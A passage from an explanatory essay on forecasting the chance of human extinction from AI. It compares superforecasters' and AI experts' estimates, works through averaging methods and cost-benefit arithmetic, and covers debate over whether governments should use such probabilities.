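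The worry about new ideas applies mainly to researchers. The field loses nothing if a nurse or an accountant adopts someone else's probability.

### Habits from short-range questions

Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, raises a different objection in an essay on forecasting AI, arguing that superforecasters are an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions. They get good by making predictions, seeing the results and adjusting, and nobody can do this many times with questions that take decades to settle. They may also learn habits that work only in the short run. For example, expecting slower change than most people do is a good habit for predicting the next six months but possibly a bad one for predicting the next 50 years. Sempere adds that today's forecasters learned their habits during a period of fairly slow technological change.

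Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, quoted this argument approvingly on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks most people who do that work have little faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions.

Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years.

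A forum user called Arepo replied to Aldred that people who correctly give many different events a 2% chance should fairly quickly outperform people who dismiss them all. But on the Brier score, it would take nearly 800 unrelated questions for their average lead over people who say 0% to reach two standard errors. On the logarithmic score, anyone who says exactly 0% gets an infinitely bad score the first time such an event happens. So whether forecasters learn to take small risks seriously depends a lot on how organisers score them, and the tournaments that produced superforecasters used the Brier score.

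Researchers can't easily find out whether Sempere is right. Open Philanthropy notes that the ideal experiments would take at least ten years, so most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few memorable successes or failures. Tetlock and colleagues tested forecasts over 25 years, but they chose slow-changing subjects with known precedents to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas human extinction caused by AI has no precedent.

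Sempere's argument is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about 2100 than about next year. But AI experts have no practice at forecasting decades ahead either, so it isn't a reason to trust them more. Superforecasters can also change their habits, as those in LEAP did between 2025 and 2026, when they revised their expectations for AI more than the experts did.

### How one worried writer responded

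Scott Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% before the XPT's results came out. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the study seemed almost designed to make him uneasy, because it removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts. The participants had no obvious reason to lie, and they had given sensible, similar answers to questions with plenty of past data, such as how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

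Alexander felt torn between two ideas of what it means to change your mind. The first is that your probability is whatever you still feel after hearing all the evidence, including that experts disagree with you. The second is that you should do what you would want other people to do. He wishes that people who think the moon landing was faked would trust experts over their own intuitions, so making an exception for himself seems hypocritical.

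Alexander settled on 20–25%, about a third of the way to the AI experts' 3%. He didn't go lower mainly because of McCluskey's account of the tournament. He found it easy to respect unnamed experts, but much harder once he heard their arguments, such as that AI would never understand cause and effect. He also joked that he was following the example of the superforecasters and experts, who had refused to defer to each other.

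McCluskey's reaction to the arguments is understandable, but he saw only a small part of the tournament, and the sceptics in FRI's later study kept their low estimates after much longer discussions. Alexander's response is also hard for others to copy, because he describes 20–25% as the lowest number his intuition would accept.

One of his suggestions is more widely useful. People could act on an estimate that takes others' views into account but separately record what they would have believed on their own. Otherwise, if Alexander lowers his estimate because of the experts and the experts then raise theirs because of Alexander, each is partly responding to their own earlier opinion.

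### Combining the two estimates

Birnbaum asked for someone to "work through the math" of how far track records should move us. The simplest case is a person who has no opinion of their own and trusts only the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. With equal trust in both, the average is

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%

If track records favour the experts by 3 to 1, the experts' estimate gets three-quarters of the weight:

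0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 0.38% ≈ 2.35%

Some forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The odds are about 0.0038 for the superforecasters and 0.0309 for the experts. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 0.0109, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%.

| Weight on experts compared with superforecasters | Ordinary average | Geometric average of odds |
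|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3 to 1 | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 65 to 1 | 2.96% | 2.91% |

The ratio of 65 to 1 treats the XPT's four AI results as unrelated, which greatly exaggerates the evidence. Even weighting the experts 65 to 1 raises the ordinary average by less than a factor of two, because no average can be higher than the experts' 3%. With equal weights, switching from the geometric to the ordinary average raises the answer by about 60%, more than the roughly 40% increase from favouring the experts by 3 to 1.

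Ted Sanders questioned geometric averaging of probabilities in a forum discussion. If the chance of doom is equally likely to be 0%, 50% or 100%, the overall chance is 50%, but the geometric average is zero because it multiplies the three numbers together. Geometric averaging of odds has the same weakness when one forecaster gives a tiny number. Geometric averaging makes more sense when forecasters have seen similar evidence and differ mostly through random error. Superforecasters and AI experts seem to have quite different pictures of what advanced AI would do, and someone who doesn't know which picture is right should use the ordinary average.

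#### What the calculation assumes

Giving the experts extra weight for their benchmark forecasts assumes that forecasters who are more accurate about AI's abilities are also more accurate about its dangers. In the XPT, however, short-range accuracy showed no correlation with estimates of extinction risk. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate stays at 1.69% regardless of the benchmark results.

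The average depends more on which groups are included than on how they are weighted. The concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study ended with a median estimate of 20% for existential catastrophe, a slightly broader outcome than extinction. Giving them a tenth of the weight and splitting the rest equally between the other two groups raises the average to about 3.5%, which is higher than the XPT experts' estimate alone. An outsider could reasonably leave these participants out because FRI chose them for being worried, but several had strong forecasting records.

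The superforecasters' 0.38% is also out of date, and their own answers suggest how to revise it. When FRI surveyed them after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI did arrive by 2070. These answers imply a risk of about 0.11% without AGI. The superforecasters of 2026 expect AGI much sooner. Someone who now gives it a 60% chance by 2070 and otherwise accepts the earlier answers gets

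0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

This is nearly three times the survey's original figure, though the comparison is rough because FRI has defined AGI in different ways. But people who defer to superforecasters should defer to their current views on AI progress, not only to an extinction estimate they made before ChatGPT.

### Which way the public would move

Many Americans are worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 15% of AI experts. The survey also found that 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. But people can be concerned about jobs or fake videos without thinking that AI will kill them, so the survey doesn't show what probability they would give to extinction.

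Whether deferring to superforecasters would raise or lower the public's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI depends on how FRI worded its 2022 survey. The estimate would fall by a factor of about five if people were asked for a percentage, but rise by a factor of more than 100,000 if they were asked for odds. It is hard to say which answer people believed, or whether they had a definite belief at all.

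The public would have to expect more from AI to match the superforecasters on most other questions. LEAP's superforecasters gave twice the public's probability to an AI-driven disaster by 2050 that is much smaller than extinction, and they expect AI to change society more by 2040. Telling people only that superforecasters think extinction is very unlikely would therefore mislead them about the superforecasters' views. Someone who adopted all the forecasts would worry less about extinction but expect AI to be more powerful and cause more accidents.

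For a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, without making them less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. The participants read headlines rather than forecasts, so the results don't show whether people would move toward a forecast of 0.38% or 3%.

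Participants in the XPT saw one another's estimates for months and hardly changed their own, which suggests that people who already have firm opinions would move only a little. Members of the public have usually thought much less about extinction, and FRI shifted their answers enormously just by changing the wording, so they might move much further. But they could also quickly forget the new number, or repeat it without believing it.

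### What to believe and what to do

Two people could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about policy. In a forum discussion of superforecasters' low estimates, one person found even a 0.15% chance of catastrophe by 2100 frightening enough to justify spending more on prevention. Another thought it might be low enough to make people ask whether slowing down technology was worthwhile.

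A 0.38% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of that risk, saving about three million lives on average. If governments valued each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do, the precaution would be worth up to $3 trillion. At the experts' 3%, it would be worth up to $24 trillion. So superforecasters and experts who made this calculation would both support the precaution if it cost $100 billion. They would disagree only if it cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion.

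Delaying AI could be one of those expensive precautions. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in 20, a year's delay would mean about three million more deaths. A delay that also removed a tenth of the extinction risk would save roughly as many lives as it lost if that risk were 0.38%, and about eight times as many if it were 3%. These figures leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. They also assume that a delay would make AI safer, a separate forecast that is perhaps just as hard to make.

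#### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who write about exaggerated claims for AI, think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI extinction risk. In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they describe three ways of estimating a risk. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. AI extinction has neither a past frequency nor a reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgment. Forecasters can't show that their judgment is reliable for events this rare, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should impose burdensome restrictions based on it.

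One objection to ignoring these estimates is that governments still have to decide whether to take precautions. A government that ignores every estimate and takes no precautions is acting as if the risk were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that than for 3%.

Governments also don't always need an exact probability, because they can work out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile. With the same assumptions as before, a $100 billion precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 8,000. Both XPT groups' estimates were well above that, so someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.4% or 4% can still support the precaution.

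Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply would be that the uncertainty may be much larger than tenfold. If asking for odds instead of percentages lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, the same precaution would be worth only about $3 billion. People who have thought about these risks can disagree by even larger factors. One commenter thinks the XPT's superforecasters overestimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war about 600,000-fold, and therefore puts little trust in their AI estimates.

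Some precautions make sense whichever estimates are right. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would make sense even if AI had no chance of causing extinction, because it also makes it harder for people to build a biological weapon without AI.
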